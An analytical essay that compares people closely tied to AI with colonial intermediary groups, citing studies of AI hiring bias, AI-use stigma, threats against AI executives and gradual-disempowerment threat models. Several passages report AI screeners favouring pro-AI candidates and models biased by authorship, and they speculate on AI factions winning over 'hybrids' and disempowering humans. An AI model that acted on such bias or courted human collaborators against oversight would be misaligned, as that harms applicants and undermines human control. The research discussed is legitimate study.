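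Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Five candidates entered each pool twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model then picked four of the ten résumés, so without bias each kind of summary would have taken two places on average. They reported that the model's own summaries raised a candidate's chance of making the shortlist by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in sales and accounting.

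The simulation probably exaggerates what happens in practice, because every candidate competed against a copy with identical qualifications, so the model could choose between them based only on the writing.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The most favoured writing model earned 0.45 points more than average when the evaluators had only the letter, but the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points when the application included the candidate's CV.

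Even small differences can decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst case Pagan and colleagues found, the 25 stronger candidates for a job wrote their letters with a small, free model and the 25 weaker ones used a better model. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the letters. About two more would have lost their places anyway because of random variation in the scores.

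All the letters in this study were AI-written, so it did not test how someone who writes without help would fare. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between human and AI text on the leading models of 2026, so the size of any gate tax today is unknown. Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who can only afford models that run on a laptop, since those models came last. But many of the big chatbots have free versions, so the tax may be small for anyone willing to use AI and fall mainly on people who refuse to use it or do not know how.

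### Taste or allegiance?

Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the letters explained nearly all of the models' preferences among writers. The most important was how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, and readability also helped. A human applicant could learn to write such a letter, so preferring it doesn't necessarily mean favoring one group of writers over another.

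Simple instructions can also reduce the preference. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, the adjusted gap fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two small models with little bias vote alongside the main one cut the gap to between 23 and 30 points for all three models they tested.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that models judged a text less favourably when told that an AI wrote it, the opposite of what we would expect if models favoured AI as a group. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version fitted the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some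 saw the labels swapped.

| Who judged | Chose the AI text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People were about 14 percentage points more likely to prefer a text when it was described as human-written rather than AI-written, and models were about 34 points more likely. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "human-authored" had a similar effect. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned a human prejudice against machine creativity in training. Literature may be a special case, since readers care more about who wrote a poem than who wrote a product description. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models favor AI out of loyalty.

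Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models reward people who side with AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one treated AI as an ordinary tool, one stressed checking AI's work and keeping humans in charge, and one did not mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

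All seven models preferred every other version to the cautious one. The trusting version's lead over it (wins minus losses) ranged from 42 points with Claude 3 Haiku to 81 with GPT-4o. But the models did not consistently reward enthusiasm. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral user of AI to the trusting one by 34 points. The models often justified their choices by calling the other candidates more efficient or strategic. Many managers talk the same way, so the models may have been repeating a common view of what employers want. Attitudes to AI mattered less when candidates differed in their qualifications.

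Such a bias could still affect who gets into positions of authority. Mao and colleagues had GPT-4o play the members of company boards and vote on proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw. Boards whose members trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for boards of sceptics. This tests only how GPT-4o plays these roles, so real directors might differ much less. But if screening models filter out cautious applicants, organisations could fill up with people inclined to defer to AI without anyone choosing that policy.

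### How people judge AI users

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif began the research after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI for social reasons, not because it worked badly.

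The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three studies. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got other help or none, so the penalty was not just for needing help. In a hiring task that rewarded good choices, evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. How lazy an AI user seemed also depended on how much the evaluator used AI.

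This suggests that the penalty could fade as more people use AI, but evidence from medicine suggests otherwise. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so growing up with AI may not make people more tolerant of its use.

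How people judge AI users also depends on the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when they were open about it and gave good reasons. People who used it to write code or organise a schedule were criticised far less. Someone who receives a love letter expects the sender to have written it, but few people care who arranged a meeting.

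According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, people also give less help to colleagues who work with AI, because they see those colleagues as dependent on it. This is a small version of the isolation Bonacich described among trading minorities. A worker whose colleagues stop helping has more reason to turn to AI.

AI users can often avoid the penalty by keeping quiet about their use, much as some Anglo-Indians passed as Europeans. The Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that fear of harsh judgment can lead employees to hide their use. Hiding it would be much harder for someone with a visible brain implant, or for a business that openly runs on AI agents.

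None of these reactions amounts to treating AI users as traitors, since thinking a colleague is lazy is very different from suspecting he would help an enemy. Researchers mostly ask whether AI users seem competent and warm, and *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users* organises its review of the field around those two dimensions. More than a billion people now use AI, so ordinary users are too numerous to be a small caste that everyone else could single out. A stigma on people who depend on AI much more heavily is easier to imagine, but these experiments did not test for one.

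### Threats against people who work in AI

The clearest hostility is toward the people who build AI. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes several incidents from April 2026. Someone threw an incendiary device at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers had found a manifesto that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors.

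Five days after that attack, a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat against the children of its employees.

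Ellis and colleagues call this a surge, and San Francisco police records show several threats against staff at the two companies. But a few incidents in one city can't establish how fast such threats are growing, or whether AI executives face more of them than other prominent executives. The experiments on AI users measure an average reaction carefully, but only in its mildest form.

The attack on Altman's house also differs from the attacks on hybrids that pessimists predict. Altman runs a company that develops AI, so opponents of AI could hold him partly responsible for it. A person with a brain implant or a chatbot for a partner has no such power over AI's development, and we can't assume that anger at executives would extend to them. The alleged threat against employees' children is a more troubling sign, because the children had no part in building AI. In Indonesia, too, some attackers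 extended blame from people who had served the Dutch to children who could not have done so.

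## What the cases share and whether it carries over to human-AI groups

Intermediate groups fared too differently to fit a single pattern. Uganda gave most of its Asians 90 days to leave, while in Mexico people of mixed descent became the majority.

| Group | Size | What it did | Arms or property | Who set membership | How power shifted and what each side did | What became of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
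| Jews in the Pale | 11% of the population | Lent money, traded grain | Loans and stock | The state, by religion | Turmoil met bad harvests. Neighbours attacked, and officials mostly tried to stop them | Many deaths, and flight to big cities and the United States |
| Muslim traders in Indian ports | Unknown | Linked local weavers to overseas buyers | Overseas contacts | Open to converts | Europeans took the ocean trade. Hindus and Muslims kept their joint institutions | Far fewer riots than in similar towns |
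| Asians in Uganda | About 1% | Bought cotton, ran shops and factories | Shops, factories, estates | Colonial law, then citizenship officials | Britain left and restricted entry. Uganda seized property | Expulsion, and few returned |
| Anglo-Indians | About 0.03% | Ran railways and telegraphs, policed strikes | Salaried posts, and arms under British command | Officials, by male descent | Britain left. Congress gave temporary quotas and seats | Gradual loss of posts, and heavy emigration |
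| Indo-Europeans | About 200,000 | Clerks, overseers, soldiers | Salaries and European status | Law, through the father | Japan conquered, then surrendered. Militias attacked, and the Dutch fought to return | Killings, then migration to the Netherlands |
| Coloured South Africans | About 9% | Preferred workers, courted as allies | Votes until 1956, some homes | Officials and neighbours' opinions | White governments cut their rights. The majority won power in 1994 | Stayed, with equal rights |
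| Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue | About 5% | Filled the militia and rural police | Land, slaves and arms | Law, by ancestry and papers | Whites cut their rights, then France restored them during the slave revolt | Massacres, but some families later ruled Haiti |
| Tlaxcalans | 12,060 taxpayers in 1628 | Fought beside the Spanish, settled the north | Land, a council, at first an army | Province and noble descent | Spain grew stronger. It kept most promises about land, few about money | Tlaxcala is still a separate state |
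| Mexicans of mixed descent | 22% in 1810, 59% in 1921 | No single function | Little in common | Priests, marriage, language, dress | Both sides in the independence war sought soldiers and dropped castes | Became the majority |

Wealth alone protected none of these groups. Amin's government took the Ugandan Asians' shops, and apartheid officials took Coloured families' homes. The groups that kept the most had something their rivals could not easily take over: contacts across the ocean in Gujarat, troops with their own officers in Saint-Domingue, and large numbers in Mexico. Groups with open membership also tended to do better, though Tlaxcala's nobles guarded their ranks closely and still kept a good deal for three centuries. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages.

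### How the rival predictions did

As Bonacich would expect, East African governments had to use permits, nationalisation and expulsion to remove Asian traders after independence. If a status gap alone had kept the traders in business, independence should have been enough to end their role.

Her starting point fits the cases less well. Many Ugandan Asians sought citizenship and still stayed in trade, and the Bohras of Gujarat, who descend largely from local converts, have no other homeland to save for. Mandorff's theory explains both groups better because it requires only a small group whose members socialise with each other.

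Doubt about the future recurs across the cases of violence. Grosfeld and colleagues found that bad harvests led to pogroms only in times of political turmoil, and the killings on Java and around Port-au-Prince happened while rival forces were fighting over who would govern. Neither business rivalry nor threatened rulers can explain all the violence. African businessmen led the 1959 boycott in Buganda while Britain still governed, but 13 years later the head of state attacked the same community. Russian officials mostly tried to stop pogroms.

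Order also collapsed in the Punjab in 1947, but there rioters largely spared Anglo-Indians, because the conflict was between religions. Judging from a handful of cases, turmoil seems to endanger a group only if attackers think it belongs to the enemy or holds something they want.

Family ties to the majority helped traders more than they helped people of mixed descent. Madagascar's Chinese, who often marry Malagasy people, suffer fewer attacks than its Indians. In Indonesia, militias killed Indo-Europeans, although all of them had Indonesian ancestors. Relatives in the majority probably help much more in disputes over money than in disputes over loyalty.

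Degler and Stonequist were each partly right about loyalty. People often kept seeking acceptance from the side that had rejected them, as free men of colour did when they fought rebel slaves, and as most Coloured voters seem to have done in 1994. They were most likely to change sides when the dominant side excluded them and the subordinate side had something to offer. Pétion changed sides in 1802, when France was revoking equality in Guadeloupe and former slaves could supply most of an army to fight the French. Young Coloured people joined the 1976 uprising after their parents had lost the vote, while the Black Consciousness movement was inviting them in.

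### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Uganda because Amin expelled almost all of its Asians at once. Few people outside the region know that Kenya and Tanzania lost many of theirs more slowly. Anyone who learned about trading minorities from the famous episodes would overestimate how often these groups are expelled or massacred. Violence looks much rarer where economists have counted every place, including the peaceful ones. In an average year almost all of the Pale was free of pogroms, and most of South Asia's medieval ports went a century without a Hindu-Muslim riot.

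Looking only at famous cases also hides successful blending, because families that blend in stop carrying the group's name. Many of the Cape's whites had mixed ancestry, and many Anglo-Indians passed as Europeans. These people crossed the racial line while it was still in place. Histories that follow only those who kept the label make the middle position look harder to leave than it was for many families.

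A third problem is that anyone looking for precedents for a fear about AI will tend to pick groups whose history resembles that fear. The cases can show that an outcome is possible and suggest what made it more likely, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is for hybrid groups.

### Patrons that left and patrons that grew stronger

A patron is a dominant side that employs or protects an intermediate group. Some patrons harmed these groups by leaving. Britain left India without securing Anglo-Indian jobs, and in 1968 it shut out many of the Asians who had settled in East Africa under its rule. On Java, most of the Dutch were still in camps or overseas when the militias began to attack Indo-Europeans.

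Other patrons cut the intermediate group's privileges as their own power grew. The East India Company did so in 1791, when it was expanding in India and its directors had plenty of young men in England to place in jobs. Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue lost rights in the 1760s as poor whites arrived, and Coloured South Africans lost voting rights and homes after 1948. In each place, members of the dominant population wanted what the intermediate group had, and the government was strong enough to let them take it.

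When a patron left, the group had to live under people who remembered its service, and the harm ranged from lost jobs in India to killings on Java. When a patron instead grew stronger, the group lost posts, votes and homes by law, usually over years, and most members survived.

If AIs grow steadily more capable, hybrids will be more like the Company's mixed-descent officers than like Ugandan Asians. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of an AI system, so the supply of substitutes for a human go-between could grow far faster than the supply of ambitious young Englishmen did. Hybrids would then lose their role task by task, as AIs learned to deal with people directly and laws allowed it. This is an inference from a pattern that appeared under three separate governments.

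Groups that lost their privileges were sometimes offered new ones when their patron was in difficulty. France gave free men of colour equality in 1792 because it needed their help against the slaves, and P. W. Botha offered Coloured people a chamber of parliament when his government wanted allies. AIs that kept getting stronger would have no reason to make such an offer, unless they were fighting each other.

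A group could also lose its AI patron. A government might shut down a whole class of systems after a disaster, or the maker of an implant might go bankrupt. People who had relied on that technology would then have to live among neighbours who had resented their advantages. This danger arises mainly if humans keep or regain control.

### Would AIs go on needing people?

Empires could do without any particular group of go-betweens, but they always needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need, more than goodwill, keeps institutions roughly in line with human wishes. People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because a state needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and its police and officials can refuse an order. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output,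 and household spending accounts for about 70% of it.

If AI takes over most of that work, wages shrink, so consumers have less say over what firms produce. The state gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits and comes to resemble a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or other outside income and can ignore most of its citizens. Automated police do not refuse orders. All of this can happen without any AI plotting it, because firms and governments that insist on keeping people in charge fall behind those that don't.

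Remedies in one area can also create dependence in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become more dependent on a state that needs them less.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most brutal past systems relied on people. That reliance gave people some influence, and it caused systems to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs. The histories of intermediate groups support this. Sonthonax freed the slaves of northern Saint-Domingue because he needed soldiers, and Mexico's rebels and royalists offered equality because each wanted support from every caste. AIs that could run farms, factories and armies by themselves would have no such reason to bargain. If AI is heading there, the colonial cases are too optimistic a guide to how long an intermediate group can keep its position.

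Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the rich. It assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. AIs and robots then run the economy, the state enforces property rights, and a small group of shareholders does nothing that either side needs. The shareholders' wealth consists of legal claims that hold only as long as the state honours them. In a serious war, the state wants their factories, so it arrests them and changes the ownership records.

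States usually hesitate to seize private wealth because people stop working, investing and inventing when they expect the government to take what they have. Aligned AIs, meaning AIs that do what they are told, would work just as hard for the new owners. Borretti then extends the argument to the officials who did the seizing. They think slowly and need sleep, so a state that leaves its defence to AI will beat one that waits for its president to decide.

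In Uganda, Amin handed Asian firms to people who had often never run one, which contributed to a collapse in manufacturing. A government that seized a company run by AIs would avoid this kind of loss because it would keep the entire staff. In Bramoullé and Morault's model, taking a group's wealth becomes more tempting when less of it is lost in the process. Neither the Ugandan case nor the model was about AI, so applying them here is an inference.

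The essay would be more convincing with a historical case of a class that lost its property because it had lost its function. Ugandan Asians lost theirs while they were still very useful. English landowners are a better test, and two opposed camps have cited aristocrats. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett observes that the aristocracy declined and that people generally don't think this was bad. Both are right. Many landowners lost influence but kept their houses, so a group can become unnecessary without becoming destitute. Landowners' heirs could also go into business or law, but that would not help people whom AI outperforms at everything.

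Borretti concedes that people might keep productive roles through comparative advantage. An AI that is better than a person at two jobs may still leave one of them to the person, because its time is worth more in the other. This division of work would give AIs a reason to stay at peace with people, but it does not guarantee people a living wage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AIs may outbid people for land and energy, which could put even necessities out of reach.

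The most forceful reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them, and that governments can tax any wages AIs earn. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power as long as their AIs are aligned, because those AIs would warn them truthfully and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of people. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

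Writers also disagree about whether property rights would survive. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* discusses a scenario in which today's distribution of wealth becomes permanent rights over space, and some people buy up others' galaxies. The essay objects that this would be wrong, but ranks it among the best realistic outcomes. *Dos Capital* doubts that anyone would respect property rights on that scale. It also argues that if AIs may own capital, those that people set to earn the highest returns will end up with nearly all of it.

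Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that everyone loses, but it offers little to most hybrids, who would neither run a government nor own much of an AI company. On his account, their fate would depend on what a small human elite wanted from them, much as the fate of Coloured South Africans depended on a white elite.

Another reply is that people will keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, acknowledges that such corporations could increase inequality but predicts that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. The case of the Cape's Coloured voters suggests that such rights can be lost, since the government got around their constitutional guarantee in five years. But those voters were a minority, whereas human voters facing AI corporations would at first hold all the votes.

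*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for distinguishing dependence from permanent disempowerment. People constantly delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this standard, a hybrid who relies on AI for every decision but can still switch providers, sue or vote is not yet permanently disempowered.

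Jha found that trading minorities were safest when nobody could seize or copy what they supplied. AIs can learn most skills, but they can't copy a legal right to sign a contract or appear in court, because people grant that right through law. The law would therefore protect hybrids, as colonial law protected Asian traders in Uganda from African competitors, and hybrids could lose that protection if the law changed. Human fronts would be worth much less, for example, if the proposed AI corporations could sign contracts for themselves.

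### Joining, leaving and being found out

Children in colonial societies generally inherited their parents' category, although people could sometimes hide or invent an ancestor. Dependence on AI is not hereditary. Unless parents give their children implants, each generation of hybrids will have to form anew, and a group that people keep joining and leaving is harder to turn into a caste.

The ability to leave also gives a group bargaining power. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which introduces an interview with Jha, lists among his conditions for peace that the more vulnerable group has good options elsewhere, so it can credibly threaten to stop work or leave. Many Ugandan Asians had such an option because they held British nationality. An office worker who can do the job without AI also has one, but an implant user has a weaker one and an uploaded mind may have none. The people most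 useful to an AI could therefore be the least able to refuse it. Nobody has measured this, because the deepest forms of human-AI union do not exist yet.

Leaving the group may not end suspicion either. Some Indo-Europeans chose Indonesian nationality, but officials and employers still regarded them as Dutch. Someone who had an implant removed might also remain under suspicion, especially if a database still listed the operation.

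Group size matters as well. Casual AI users are too numerous to become outcasts, but people with implants would start as a small minority, and it is unclear which group the public would mean by "hybrids". If most people merged deeply with AI, a division between merged and unmerged people would replace the one between humans and AI. Hybrids might then be as safe as Mexico's mixed majority, and people who refused to merge might fare like Mexico's indigenous minority. Those who refused might also need help to read a contract or hold a job.

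Conflict also requires a way to tell who belongs to the group. South African officials relied on looks and reputation, which left thousands of people unsure of their classification. AI use leaves much better evidence. A neighbour can't see a subscription, but the company that sells it records the customer and often every request, and a clinic would record every implant. Governments could demand these records. Amin ordered a count of Asians ten months before he expelled them, and Japan made Europeans on Java register before it finished deciding whom to intern.

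Colonial states set the categories, but neighbours, priests and employers applied them, often generously. With AI, the power to classify would shift to a few companies and the systems they run. These would have far more information than neighbours do about how much a person depends on AI, so hybrids could pass much more easily among humans than among AIs.

### Divide and conquer

Even a strong side may prefer to split its opponents rather than fight them all. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a contest between a "pro-human movement", which wants AI to help people rather than replace them, and the companies and backers who want no such limits. Both sides in the model consist of people, but it can still help explain hybrid groups because it sets out the conditions under which members of a threatened side will unite.

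The contest is a series of battles, each between one part of one movement and one part of the other. The pro-human movement has m parts, the opposing movement has n, and the opponents' total strength is s times the pro-human movement's. The pro-human movement wins each battle with probability n / (n + sm). A win moves the front one step into the opponents' territory and a loss moves it one step back, until one side has no parts left. With k = sm/n, the pro-human movement's chance of winning the contest is (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m+n)), or m / (m + n) when k equals 1.

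Take an invented case in which the opponents are united and twice as strong, so n = 1 and s = 2.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |

Splitting hurts a group because each part has to face a united enemy alone. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best strategy whenever the opponents are strong enough. Some division can help against a weak or divided opponent, since the group can lose one part without losing the contest.

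Uniting can require sacrifices, such as joining a strike on behalf of someone else's profession. In the invented case, going from two parts to one raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points, so a member gains from joining only if victory is worth more than 10.5 times the sacrifice. Members may refuse because they care little about the future, underestimate the harm, or think the contest is already won or lost. "Collaborationists" refuse even when uniting requires no sacrifice, because they expect to be better off if the other side wins. Park and Tegmark count specialists who earn high salaries by automating other people's jobs among the collaborationists. They also describe a race to get people hooked on AI products, such as artificial romantic partners, before the public organises against them.

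Hybrids are an obvious audience for a collaborationist offer, because limits on AI would reduce their income or abilities, and an AI company or an AI could promise to protect both. The model depends on what members believe they will gain, and they may be wrong. Hertzog courted Coloured men in the 1920s, but after Africans were removed from the common voters' roll, a later government removed Coloured voters too. An AI faction's promise to its hybrids would deserve suspicion for the same reason, since the faction would no longer need their support once it had beaten its other opponents. The model doesn't include hybrids, so applying it to them is an inference.

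The model's logic is more useful than its numbers. It assumes that splitting a movement does not change its total strength, and that any member can veto a coalition, so a single collaborationist is enough to prevent unity. Its historical evidence includes only cases where dividing the enemy worked, such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign, and not cases where this failed. It also assumes that the two sides are already defined, but if Barnett is right that AIs and people will fight in mixed coalitions, there will be no single human movement for hybrids to betray.

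The weaker side can also divide the stronger one. Park and Tegmark regard whistleblowers at AI companies as a way for the pro-human movement to divide its opponents. Hybrids could do something similar, because they would see what AIs were doing before most people did. Free men of colour in Saint-Domingue likewise bargained most successfully when they could fight for either side.

### What to watch for

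Some observations would count in favour of erasure. The penalty people now impose on colleagues who use AI would fade, even for heavy users. Laws and employers would stop asking how closely someone works with AI, as Mexico's new congress told officials to stop recording origins. Access would have to be cheap and nearly universal, or the merged would become a new upper rank. The most telling evidence would be AI systems that kept serving their human partners faithfully after cheaper or faster partners became available, which would suggest a bond that does not depend on usefulness. No colonial patron stayed loyal to its intermediaries for long once it had better alternatives.

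If hybrids served as a buffer, it would show in the kinds of work they do. Borretti imagines doctors who keep their jobs as a "human liability crumple zone" around the AI. These doctors would take the blame for the AI as the shopkeeper did for the governor. Other signs would include laws that require a human signature on decisions an AI has made, and a concentration of hybrids in unpopular tasks such as evictions, debt collection and layoffs. If pay for the people who sign fell, that would suggest that AIs or their owners needed them less.

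Resentment could also come from ordinary competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents acting alone. The first rival to undercut an accountant may therefore be another accountant who uses AI, someone clients and colleagues know by name. Bonacich would expect competitors and unions to lead the hostility and to aim it at that person rather than the AI.

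Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers attacked threshing machines. He imagines a conflict between two groups of people, with an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs and workers whose livelihoods depend on AI on one side and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or independence to it on the other. Hybrids would belong to the loyalists, and the radicals would treat them as enemies instead of go-betweens. Signs of such a conflict would include attacks on data centres, AI firms and heavy users alike, and parties that campaigned mainly for or against AI.

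National borders could also become the main division. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that employees of AI laboratories have the least to fear and that people in the many countries without frontier AI have the most. If national borders mattered most, an American with an implant and an American without one would be on the same side, while a Kenyan with the same implant would depend on a foreign supplier. Evidence for this would include governments cutting off AI services to rival countries, and wars in which each side had its own AIs and hybrids.
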